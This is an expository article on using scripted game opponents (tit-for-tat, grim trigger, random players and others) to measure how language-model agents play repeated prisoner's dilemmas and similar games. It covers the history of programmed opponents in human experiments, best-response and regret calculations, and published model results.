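# Fixed-strategy probes: measuring how language-model agents respond to scripted opponents

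## What a scripted opponent is and why experimenters use one

A fixed-strategy probe is a game between a language model and a program, used to measure how the model responds. The program, called a scripted opponent, follows a rule that the experimenter writes before the game begins and keeps the same for every model. The language model, together with its prompt and settings, is called the tested agent. Psychologists were already using this method with people by about 1960, pairing them with opponents who followed a fixed plan, and economists later adopted it to study their own questions.

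For example, the agent and the program might play a ten-round game, choosing at the same moment in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each round is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet for many rounds and see the result of each, the game is called the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and defecting now may make the other player less likely to cooperate later.

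Suppose the program cooperates in all ten rounds, whatever the agent does. An agent that always cooperates scores 30 points, while one that always defects scores 50. The cooperating agent may have given up the 20 points for several reasons. It may never have found out that defection was safe, because a program that would retaliate behaves the same way as this one until the agent defects. It may give some weight to the other player's score. Or it may have reproduced a familiar pattern from its training text without working anything out. Other records are easier to interpret. An agent that cooperates for three rounds, defects in the fourth, meets no retaliation and defects to the end (44 points) has found the weakness and used it. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation had some evidence that defection was safe but passed up the extra points.

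A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless its prompt includes them, so the experimenter's software runs the game as a loop. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, describe a typical one. Part of their prompt stays fixed and gives the payoffs and the goal, to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run". The rest changes each round and contains a log of past moves and a request for the next one. The software reads the model's reply, works out the scripted opponent's move from its rule, adds both moves to the log and sends the updated prompt. Fontana and colleagues ran 100 rounds per game and repeated each game 100 times because a model's replies vary from run to run.

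Details of the loop can affect play as much as any disposition of the model. Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded, and first quizzed them on the rules and the log. Llama 2 did noticeably worse on questions about the score when it had to add up the points itself, so they put running totals in the prompt. Wording is another such detail. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) named the two moves L and R to avoid the game's usual vocabulary, although a model might still recognise the game from its conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

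### Six scripts and three kinds of opponent

Most experiments use a small set of rules. Fontana and colleagues chose their rules, including the six below, because earlier studies had found that such rules described more than 75% of human play in the samples those studies examined. The last column shows what each program does if the agent defects once after a run of cooperation and then cooperates again.

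| Script | Rule | Kind | After a single defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC (always cooperate) | Cooperates in every round | Stateless | Goes on cooperating |
| ALLD (always defect) | Defects in every round | Stateless | Goes on defecting |
| RANDOM | Cooperates with a set probability, often one half | Stateless | Keeps the same probability |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | Cooperates first, then copies the agent's previous move | Reactive | Defects once, then cooperates |
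| GRIM (grim trigger) | Cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for the rest of the game | Reactive | Defects to the end |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift), or Pavlov | Repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3, changes it after scoring 1 or 0 | Reactive | Defects until the agent defects again |

The entry for WSLS looks odd but follows from the rule. When the agent defects, the program scores 0 and switches to defection. If the agent then goes back to cooperating, the program scores 5 and keeps defecting, so the agent scores 0 each round it cooperates. Only a second defection by the agent, which leaves both players with 1 point, makes the program switch back to cooperation.

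Stateless opponents ignore the history of the game. The agent can't influence their later moves, so it only has to work out the rule and choose the best move against it. Reactive opponents respond to the agent's moves by a fixed rule, so the agent has to weigh the points it gains now against the points it will lose when the opponent responds. Adaptive opponents learn statistics of the agent's play, also by a fixed rule. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might count the agent's throws and play whatever beats the most frequent one. It will behave differently against different agents, but it still counts as scripted because its learning rule is the same for all of them.

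Two agents that face TFT may therefore see quite different sequences of moves. The experimenter holds the rule constant, so any difference in the program's moves results from something the agents did. With RANDOM, chance also causes differences, which is another reason to repeat each game many times.

### When both players are language models

Many researchers let two language models play each other, but this makes it hard to tell which player is responsible for the result, because changing either one can change how both behave. For example, if two players both follow tit-for-tat and one defects by accident in round three, the other copies that defection in round four, while the first goes back to cooperating. They swap roles in round five and keep alternating until the game ends. Each log then shows a player that defects every second round, even though both follow the same cooperative rule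 and only one made a mistake.

Games in which both players always cooperate reveal just as little about their strategies. Pal and colleagues asked five models from 2024 and 2025 what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, 50 times per question. The answers differed a good deal. GPT-4o cooperated only if both players had just cooperated, which is GRIM. Claude Sonnet 4 always defected after the other player had exploited it and otherwise cooperated. Llama 3.3 cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after being exploited. Yet when the models played one another for ten rounds or more, with no announced end, every game was fully cooperative. When the prompt fixed the length at exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models never defected. A reader of those games could not have told GPT-4o from Llama 3.3, but an opponent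 scripted to defect once would have begun to separate them on the next move.

Pal and colleagues have reservations about games against simple programs because the games record outcomes but leave the rule that produced them unknown. This is a fair criticism of using a single script. An agent that never defects against ALLC faces the same situation every round, so its log doesn't show how it would respond to a betrayal. Against ALLD, the agent meets only betrayal. Experimenters address this limitation by using several scripts that together put the agent in different situations.

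Asking a model directly for its rule can also miss the effect of earlier rounds, as the same study shows. Questions about a single previous round suggested that Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperates after mutual cooperation. But when the prompt described the last two rounds, the model defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. In a full game, the agent normally sees this longer history.

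### Programmed opponents in experiments on people

Social psychologists began using scripted opponents to learn what kind of conduct leads an adversary to cooperate. *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (Keiffer and Deutsch, 1967) credits Solomon's 1960 experiments with three plans for a stooge: always cooperate, match the subject, or always compete. Keiffer and Deutsch turned these into programs equivalent to ALLC, TFT and ALLD and had them play 192 people, who believed they were meeting a new person every 30 trials. The matching program drew the most cooperation, while subjects exploited the unconditional cooperator in most versions of the game. Keiffer and Deutsch argued that the matching program worked best because it gives subjects the most information, by rewarding cooperation and punishing its absence.

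Earlier opponents affected how subjects played against later ones, even though subjects had been told their partners were new. The experimenters therefore analysed only the first 30 of each subject's 120 trials, with six cases for each combination of game and program. A language model carries nothing over if it starts each game with an empty log, but the problem returns if the experimenter leaves the earlier games in the prompt.

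By 1971 there was enough of this work to fill a 35-page journal review, *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oskamp, 1971). *Elicitation of Cooperation by Retaliatory and Nonretaliatory Strategies in a Mixed-Motive Game* (1973) attributed the unclear evidence on pacifist and retaliatory opponents to confounded manipulations and inadequate designs. Confounding can also arise with the scripts in the table. ALLC and TFT differ in whether they retaliate, but against a subject who defects often, they also differ in how much they cooperate overall.

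Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, called Oskamp's review comprehensive but found that it did not address whether people notice small differences in how reliably an opponent reciprocates. They had 41 young West Germans play a computer that copied the subject's last move with probability *p* and otherwise did the opposite. Mutual cooperation paid 5 pfennigs and mutual defection paid nothing. If only one player defected, the defector won 8 and the cooperator lost 3. Someone who always cooperates earns on average 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 3, per round, while someone who always defects earns 8(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 11/16, so constant cooperation is the best play above that value and constant defection is the best play below it.

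The experimenters set *p* at 5/8 in some games and 7/8 in others, below and above the threshold at which cooperation began to pay best. Subjects cooperated in 30% of rounds against the less reliable copier and 49% against the more reliable one. They adjusted in the right direction, but still defected more than half the time where cooperation paid best. Pool and Grofman remark that they could use a rational benchmark only because the opponent was a program. Some subjects also received a hint, from a "spy in the computer room", that the computer was following a strategy that might depend on their moves. Across all games against the 5/8 copier, subjects with the hint cooperated in 37% of rounds and those without it in 25%, although cooperating there lost them money. The groups were small, but the hint clearly did not have the effect the experimenters had expected, which is relevant to anyone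 who writes prompts.

The field's best-known script, tit-for-tat, comes from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. In 1979 he invited specialists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and he reported the outcome in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen entries and RANDOM met in pairs for 200 rounds under the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points and won again in a second tournament among 63 programs. The tournaments had no human subjects, but later experimenters took opponents and payoffs from them.

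Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore the player it is facing. It came first on total points but last on number of pairings won. They also used the first tournament's scores to replay it in two stages, for all 756,756 ways of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%. A strategy's total score depends on which opponents it faces, and a language model's average likewise depends on which scripts are included, so the score against each script is worth reporting separately.

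Economists used computer players for a different purpose, to study why people contribute in public goods games. In these games, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. People contribute more than self-interest would suggest, either from kindness or because they have not understood the incentives. In 2002, Houser and Kurzban tried to separate the two in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*. Each player had 50 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to its owner if kept, or half a cent to each of the four group members if contributed. Some subjects played with three other people, and the rest played with three computers. The experimenters told the second group that they were playing with computers whose contributions were fixed in advance, and announced the computers' total contribution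 before each decision.

Contributing to a pot shared with computers helps no other player and costs the contributor money, yet these subjects still gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounts for about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game. They note that this assumes subjects believed the instructions, were not being generous to the experimenter, and did not mind looking greedy. Confusion also appeared to explain all of the decline in giving over ten rounds. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) instead withheld the information subjects needed to understand the game. They estimated that learning under those conditions accounts for at least 41% of the change in giving over time. The exact share is uncertain, but some apparent kindness is error,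 and a language model's cooperation with ALLC may also be error.

What the subject knows about the opponent affects what experimenters can conclude. Houser and Kurzban could rule out kindness towards the other players only because their subjects knew those players were machines. A prompt like Pal and colleagues', which describes the opponent as "another agent", does not rule out kindness.

Shachat and Swarthout (2003), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, tested whether people notice that an opponent's random play is lopsided. The opponent had to pass for an ordinary player, so they told the 102 students only that they would face the same "decision maker" for 200 rounds. It was a computer that chose Left with a fixed probability, between 19% and 91% depending on the subject. The game was a zero-sum version of matching pennies. A subject in the row player's role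 won 1 token if both players chose Left, 2 if both chose Right, and nothing otherwise.

If the computer plays Left with probability *q*, the row player earns an average of *q* tokens from Left and 2(1 − *q*) from Right. These are equal at *q* = 2/3, the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own play alone. Most subjects shifted towards the better move once the computer was more than about 15 percentage points away from that value. Individuals varied widely, and some column players failed to profit even from a computer that played Left only about 30% of the time. At *q* = 0.75, a perfect row player earns 0.75 tokens per round instead of 0.67, a difference that is hard to detect in 200 noisy rounds and gives the player little reason to pursue it. At *q* = 0.91, Left earns 0.91 and Right 0.18, so failure to exploit the computer is much stronger evidence about a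 subject's ability than it is at *q* = 0.75.

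## What can be computed when the opponent's rule is known

Once an experimenter fixes the opponent's rule, only the tested agent still has decisions to make. The game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker. It consists of states, actions, and the points earned and next state for each action in each state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out when this holds exactly. If all the other players follow fixed policies, the best policy in the decision process is also the best response, meaning the play that earns the most against those players. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore calculate the best possible score before the agent moves.

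The state must contain everything the opponent's next move depends on. ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM need only one state because their moves don't depend on the past. Tit-for-tat needs two states, because its next move is whatever the agent did last. GRIM also needs two, because its next move depends only on whether the agent has ever defected. For an opponent that remembers the last *k* rounds, *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) uses the list of the last *k* pairs of moves as the state. The prisoner's dilemma has four possible pairs, so an opponent with a three-round memory needs 64 states. If the agent knows when the game will end, the state must also include the number of rounds left.

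Adaptive opponents fit the same scheme. If a rock-paper-scissors program counts the agent's throws, those counts are its memory and become part of the state. The calculation grows with the length of the game, but it's still possible because the program's rule stays fixed during play. When both players are learning and neither follows a known rule, the best play for each keeps shifting as the other changes, and Garrido-Merchán's result no longer applies.

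### The best score against each script

In the ten-round game from the previous section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a last round that the agent knows about, the agent's best play against tit-for-tat can be calculated by working backwards from the end. With one round left, the agent should defect, which earns 5 if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and 1 if it is about to defect. With two rounds left and tit-for-tat about to cooperate, cooperating earns 3 now and 5 in the last round, for a total of 8, while defecting earns 5 now and 1 in the last round, for a total of 6. Repeating this step shows that the best total with *n* rounds left is 3*n* + 2. For the whole game that is 32, which the agent earns by cooperating nine times and then defecting.

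An early defection against tit-for-tat loses the agent only one point if it cooperates in the next round. It earns 5 from the defection and 0 in the next round, when the program defects in return, and then both cooperate again. Two rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned it 6. GRIM never cooperates again after a defection. An agent that cooperates with it for *k* rounds and defects from then on scores 3*k* + 5 + (9 − *k*), or 2*k* + 14. That is 32 if the agent first defects in the last round and 14 if it defects from the start.

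The table gives the best score against each script and the expected scores of three simple players. The coin-flipper cooperates with probability one half in every round.

| Script | Best play | Best score | Always defect | Always cooperate | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Defect throughout | 50 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| ALLD | Defect throughout | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| RANDOM (one half) | Defect throughout | 30 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
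| TFT | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 14 | 30 | 24.3 |
| GRIM | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 14 | 30 | 12.0 |
| WSLS | Cooperate nine times, then defect (among others) | 32 | 30 | 30 | 24.3 |

WSLS has several best responses. Two defections in a row score 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation, and bring the program back to cooperation. An agent that defects in the first eight rounds, cooperates in the ninth and defects in the tenth also scores 32, so its early defections are not errors.

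The best response also depends on how the game ends. Garrido-Merchán analyzes play against tit-for-tat in a game with no fixed end, in which each round counts for a fraction γ of the round before. γ can be read as the probability that the game continues for another round. At γ = 0.6, always cooperating is worth 7.5 points, always defecting 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation 7.81, so alternating is best. At γ = 0.8, the three values are 15, 9 and 13.89, so always cooperating is best. The best response changes from alternating to always cooperating at γ = 2/3.

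In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told their model before each move that the game had a 70% chance of continuing, which is just above this threshold. At γ = 0.7, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat is worth 10 points and alternating is worth 9.8. Cooperation is the best choice, as they assume, but an agent that alternates loses only 2% of the available points. If the stated chance had been 60%, alternating would have been the best choice.

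### Regret when the opponent reacts

The oracle baseline is the score of a player that knows the opponent's rule and plays the best response. In a negotiation, for example, this player knows the lowest price a scripted seller will accept. Regret is the oracle baseline minus the tested agent's score. An agent that cooperates in every round has a regret of 20 against ALLC, 10 against ALLD and 2 against GRIM.

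Against RANDOM, luck also affects the score. An agent that defects in all ten rounds has an expected score of 30 points, but the standard deviation is about 6, so a perfect player will often score 26 or 34. An experimenter can remove most of this noise by scoring the agent's choices instead of the results. Defecting earns 3 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so each cooperation lowers the expected score by 1.5 points.

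Researchers in online learning usually use a different measure, external regret, which compares the agent's score with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use tit-for-tat to show how this measure misleads when the opponent reacts to the agent's moves. With the payoffs used here, which are five times theirs, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for ten rounds score 30 each. Constant defection against ten cooperations would have earned 50, so each player has an external regret of 20, which grows by 2 with every extra round. But a player who had defected throughout would have scored 14, because the other would have defected from the second round on.

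Liu and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for how the opponent would respond to the changed moves. By that measure, each tit-for-tat player loses only what it could have gained by defecting in the last round, which is 2 points here, however long the game. The oracle baseline in a fixed-strategy probe must also account for these reactions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that in some settings where payoffs depend on recent moves as well as the current one, any strategy that keeps external regret low must build up a large regret once reactions are counted, and vice versa.

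### Other baselines

Regret measures how far an agent fell short of perfect play, but not whether the shortfall is unusual. Experimenters judge that by comparing the agent with imperfect players.

Uniform random play, which picks every legal action with equal probability, is not a natural minimum for performance in the prisoner's dilemma. The coin-flipper in the table scores 40 against ALLC, ten points more than an agent that always cooperates, though nobody would call it the better strategist. In more complicated games, random play is usually easy to beat. In *RuleSmith* (2026), a project on balancing the rules of a strategy game, even InternVL3.5-2B, a very small model, won every game against a random player with strategy guidance in its prompt.

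Equilibrium play is what a player would do if both sides reasoned perfectly and each expected this of the other. In the ten-round dilemma with a known end, it means defecting in every round. Defection is best in round ten whatever has happened before, so play in round nine can't change round ten, and defection is best in round nine too. The same argument applies to each earlier round. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in every round earns 14 points out of a possible 32. Equilibrium play makes more sense as a baseline in two-player zero-sum games, where it guarantees at least a certain average payoff against any opponent, though it gives up the chance to profit from a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each move with probability one third.

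A good score may also reflect a bad opponent. Garrido-Merchán describes a zero-sum game that is worth 4.74 points to one of the players when both play optimally. Against one fixed opponent, the same player earns 6.71 with a non-equilibrium strategy because the opponent plays badly. To measure a player by itself, an experimenter can fix the player's strategy and search for the opponent that does best against it. The amount this opponent could gain is the player's exploitability.

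Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Beyond Reasoning* on Solly, a program they had trained to play a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly won 60% of 1,000 two-player hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against OpenAI's o3, but 44% against a network trained only to beat it. The network may have missed some of Solly's weaknesses, so its winnings set only a lower limit on Solly's exploitability. A method that needs less computation is to take the most successful opponent from a ready-made collection. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this method found, on average, about 75% of the exploitability that specially trained opponents found.

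Human play is a different kind of baseline because it shows what people do rather than what is optimal. The comparison is only fair if people and models have the same information. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) based its prompts on the instructions that 411 people had received before playing the same rock-paper-scissors programs. They knew that each program's strategy was fixed but didn't know what it was. The choice of people also matters. Dewey and colleagues recruited veterans of the Liar's Poker games played on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. Solly won 48 of 100 two-player hands against them and lost an average of $4 per hundred hands, with a standard error of $10, so the match didn't show who was better.

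Simple reference strategies help show whether a language model outperforms a rule that fits in one sentence. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares models with 240 such strategies, but even one or two can be informative. Against the six scripts in the table, tit-for-tat would average 25.1 points per game, always defecting would average 24.7, and the oracle would average 31. A model that averages 25 does no better than tit-for-tat, even if it reasons at length about each opponent.

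The oracle knows the opponent's rule and the tested agent usually doesn't, so a Bayesian player is a fairer comparison. It starts with a prior probability for each rule the opponent might be following, updates these probabilities after every move, and chooses the play with the highest expected total payoff. The player in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025), for instance, starts with a prior over reactive strategies and updates it each round.

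Some experimenters put the opponent's possible rules in the prompt, which makes the Bayesian answer easy to work out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays action A with probability 0.82 in red rounds and 0.5 in blue rounds. Type 2 plays it with probability 0.05 in red rounds and 0.8 in blue rounds. Suppose the types are equally likely at first, and the opponent plays B in a red round and then A in a blue one. Type 1 would do this with probability 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, and type 2 with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The probability of type 2 is now 0.76/0.85, or about 89%, and the chance of seeing A in the next red round is about 13%. The experimenter can compare that 13% with the model's prediction.

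A Bayesian player will sometimes accept a worse bet in order to learn something. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a gambler with three pulls and two slot machines. One machine is known to pay 1 point half the time, and the other has an unknown chance of paying, with every value equally likely. Using only the known machine earns 1.5 points on average. Trying the unknown one first earns 1.67, because the gambler can stay with it after a win and go back to the known machine after a loss. The gambler gives up very little to learn this, but a player in a repeated dilemma may have to give up much more.

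### Testing an opponent whose rule is hidden

ALLC, tit-for-tat and GRIM all cooperate for as long as the agent does. Until the agent defects, they are observationally equivalent, meaning that they produce the same moves, so the agent can't tell them apart from the log. After a defection, ALLC cooperates in the next round, while tit-for-tat and GRIM both defect. To separate those two, the agent has to cooperate again and see whether the program cooperates in the following round, as tit-for-tat would.

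Suppose that the agent cares only about points, the game lasts ten rounds, and the three rules are equally likely. If the agent cooperates until the last round and then defects, it scores 27 + 5 = 32 against all three. Suppose that it defects in round 1 instead and cooperates in round 2:

- Against ALLC it earns 5 and 3, learns that defection is safe, and earns 5 in each of the other eight rounds. The total is 48.
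- Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 and 0, then 3 in each of the next seven rounds, and 5 for defecting in the last. The total is 31.
- Against GRIM it earns 5 and 0, then another 0 in round 3 while it finds out that the opponent isn't tit-for-tat, and 1 in each of the last seven rounds. The total is 12.

The average is (48 + 31 + 12)/3, or about 30.3, which is less than 32. The next table compares this plan with some others.

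| Plan | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Defect in round 1, then cooperate until the rule is clear | 48 | 31 | 12 | 30.3 |
| Defect in rounds 1 and 2, then cooperate if the program has defected | 50 | 29 | 12 | 30.3 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With equal odds, a test in any round before the last earns less on average than no test, so delaying the test doesn't make it worthwhile.

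The answer changes if ALLC is more likely. Let *p* be the probability of ALLC, and let tit-for-tat and GRIM share the rest equally. Defecting in the first two rounds then earns 50*p* + 20.5(1 − *p*) on average, where 20.5 is the average of 29 and 12. This exceeds 32 when *p* is greater than 11.5/29.5, or about 0.39. Most of the risk comes from GRIM. If tit-for-tat were the only alternative to ALLC, a single test defection would earn 48*p* + 31(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 32 when *p* is greater than 1/17, or about 6%. If GRIM were the only alternative, testing would be worthwhile only if *p* were above one half.

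At equal odds, a player who makes no mistakes scores 32 against ALLC and has a regret of 18. Across the three rules, the oracle averages 38 and the Bayesian player 32. This 6-point difference comes from not knowing the rule and should not be counted as poor play. An agent that always cooperates has a regret of 20 against ALLC, but it scores only 2 points less than the best available plan. The experimenter rarely knows what prior the agent is using, if any, so even this comparison depends on an assumed prior.

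An agent that doesn't exploit ALLC may therefore be sensibly cautious, but it may also be kind or have misread the game, and the experimenter can't tell which from the score alone. The last round helps somewhat if the agent knows it is the last. Defecting then can't provoke retaliation, so caution is no reason to cooperate, and an agent that still cooperates is either giving weight to something other than its own points or making a mistake. The experimenter can also remove the need for caution by telling the agent the program's rule, and then see whether the agent starts to defect.

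The way the experimenter presents the game can also make opponents indistinguishable. Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed their model only the ten most recent rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible log is the same for tit-for-tat, GRIM and ALLD, even if earlier rounds would have distinguished them. An agent can also choose well without identifying its opponent. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, identified RANDOM correctly only 26% of the time, yet it gave defection an average probability of 87%. Constant defection is the best response to RANDOM, but an agent might also fall back on it when it has no idea who the opponent is.

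### Opponents against which every move pays the same

Against some opponents, the score doesn't measure skill. If a rock-paper-scissors program chooses uniformly at random each round, every move the agent can make is equally likely to win, tie or lose. An agent that always plays rock therefore has the same expected score as one that searches the log for patterns, and both have zero expected regret.

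The same is true of other zero-sum games in which the opponent mixes its moves at equilibrium. The mixture gives the other side no reason to prefer one of its useful moves over another. In Shachat and Swarthout's matching-pennies game, a computer that plays Left two thirds of the time is such an opponent. Larger games may contain moves that are bad even against an equilibrium opponent, and the score will show whether the agent avoids them. But to test whether an agent can detect and use a pattern, the experimenter has to write an opponent that has one.

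In the prisoner's dilemma, RANDOM also plays by chance, but the agent's choices affect its score because defecting earns twice as much as cooperating. The score shows only whether the agent defects, since RANDOM's moves contain no pattern to find.

### Several opponents and complete matches

Testing an agent against a second opponent can often separate explanations that fit its play against the first equally well. An agent that copies the other player's last move and an agent that always cooperates both score 30 against ALLC, and their logs are identical. Against ALLD, the copier cooperates only in the first round and scores 9, while the agent that always cooperates scores 0.

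Testing an agent against several opponents can also show whether kindness explains its cooperation. Suppose that the agent values each of the other player's points at *w* times one of its own, and that it knows the opponent's rule. Against ALLC, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above 2/3. Against ALLD, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so it cooperates if *w* is above 1/4. An agent kind enough to cooperate with ALLC should therefore also cooperate with ALLD. If it defects against ALLD, this simple form of kindness can't explain why it cooperates with ALLC. It may be returning the treatment it gets, or following a habit that produces the same choices.

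Comparisons of this kind need reliable estimates for each opponent, and a long log can make an estimate look more reliable than it is, because the rounds of a match depend on each other. If an agent plays 20 ten-round matches against GRIM, cooperating throughout ten and defecting throughout the other ten, it cooperates in 100 of 200 moves. Treating the moves as 200 independent observations gives a 95% confidence interval for the cooperation rate of 50% plus or minus 7 percentage points. But the agent never changed its move within a match. Treating each match as one observation widens the interval to 50% plus or minus 22 points.

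The complete game is therefore the right unit. Tirapongprasert and colleagues played 50 games against each opponent and calculated their intervals with a game-level bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples complete games with replacement and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. Wang and colleagues collected 90,000 choices from each language model in 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 programs, so the sample for any one program is 20 games.

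## Opponents that defect once, or at a set rate

The simplest fixed-strategy probe varies one property of the opponent, usually the probability *p* that it cooperates in each round, and records how the agent's play changes. The experimenter runs a set of games at each value of *p* and plots the agent's cooperation rate against *p* to get a response curve. The opponent is ALLD at *p* = 0, ALLC at *p* = 1, and RANDOM at values in between.

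A language model's response curve is easier to interpret alongside those of simple strategies. The table shows these strategies' expected cooperation rates in a 100-round game.

| Player | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ALLD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TFT | 21% | 41% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| GRIM | 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 100% |
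| WSLS | 50% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 100% |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent, so its curve is a straight line. GRIM cooperates in round *i* only if the opponent cooperated in all earlier rounds, which has probability *p* to the power *i* − 1. Even at *p* = 0.9, GRIM cooperates in only ten rounds out of 100 on average. WSLS changes its move only when the opponent defects, so it spends about half the game on each move unless the opponent always cooperates.

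### Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents

In 2024, Fontana and colleagues plotted response curves for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Almost any sequence of moves could follow from some strategy, so they couldn't tell from the moves alone whether a model had understood the game, and they used their quiz on the rules and the log to check. With the final prompt, the models answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. A model that does well on the quiz can read the rules and the log when asked about them, but it may still fail to use them when choosing a move.

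Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated when *p* was 0.4 or lower. Its cooperation rose most steeply between 0.6 and 0.7, and it cooperated in most rounds when *p* was above 0.7. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds when *p* was below 0.5, and it didn't reach full cooperation even at *p* = 1. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds at every value of *p* below 1, and in nearly all rounds at *p* = 1.

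GRIM follows one rule throughout, and its curve has the same shape as Llama 3's, so Llama 3's jump need not mean that its attitude suddenly changed. Because GRIM never forgives a defection, it cooperates to the end with an opponent that never defects, but defects most of the time against one that defects in one round out of ten.

The experiment's settings also affected the curves. When the prompt contained the complete log, Llama 2 began defecting against ALLD within about ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperation, cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues chose the ten-round log because it produced sustained defection, which they considered the only logical response to ALLD. The choice is reasonable, but it partly accounts for the low left-hand end of Llama 2's curve. Lowering the temperature,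 the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, changed GPT-3.5's curve from roughly straight to S-shaped.

### Why forgiving a random opponent never pays

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with an opponent that cooperates at random with probability *p* earns an average of 3*p* points per round. An agent that defects earns 1 + 4*p*, which is 1 + *p* more. Defecting doesn't reduce later earnings, because the opponent's moves don't depend on the agent's. The best response is therefore to defect in every round, whatever the value of *p*. The loss from cooperating grows with *p*. At *p* = 0.8, 100 rounds of cooperation earn 240 points on average and 100 rounds of defection earn 420.

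Fontana and colleagues take the general rise in cooperation as a sign of "a minimum level of strategic behavior". The rise shows that the models responded to the opponent's moves, but responding this way earned them fewer points. For *p* between 0.5 and 1, Llama 3 came closer to the best response than Llama 2 did.

Fear of retaliation can justify cooperating at first, but a random opponent's moves soon stop fitting tit-for-tat or GRIM, which removes that justification. At *p* = 1/2, the chance that nine replies all fit tit-for-tat is 1 in 512, whatever the agent does. An unreliable copier, like the one in Pool and Grofman's experiment, would take longer to rule out. Caution remains a good reason to cooperate until the last round only at *p* = 1. Llama 3 gave up about 200 points by cooperating with ALLC, but its choice is easier to defend than Llama 2's cooperation at *p* = 0.8.

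Forgiveness also means something different here. An agent's forgiveness rate, P(C|D), is how often it cooperates after the opponent has defected. Suppose tit-for-tat has just defected in reply to the agent's defection, with *n* ≥ 2 rounds left. If the agent now cooperates until the last round and then defects, it earns 0 in the next round, 3 in each of the following *n* − 2 rounds and 5 in the last, for a total of 3*n* − 1. If it defects to the end, it earns *n*. Forgiving tit-for-tat therefore lowers the agent's score at first but raises its total within two rounds. Forgiving a random opponent lowers the agent's score by 1 + *p* points on average and has no effect on what the opponent does next.

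Fontana and colleagues' measure of forgiveness assumes that the opponent can make amends. It counts a refusal to forgive each time the agent keeps defecting after an opponent that defected has "sought forgiveness" by cooperating. But a random opponent that cooperates after defecting has only drawn a different move. The measure still describes how the agent treats an inconsistent opponent, but it can't show whether the agent is able to restore cooperation with an opponent that responds to its moves.

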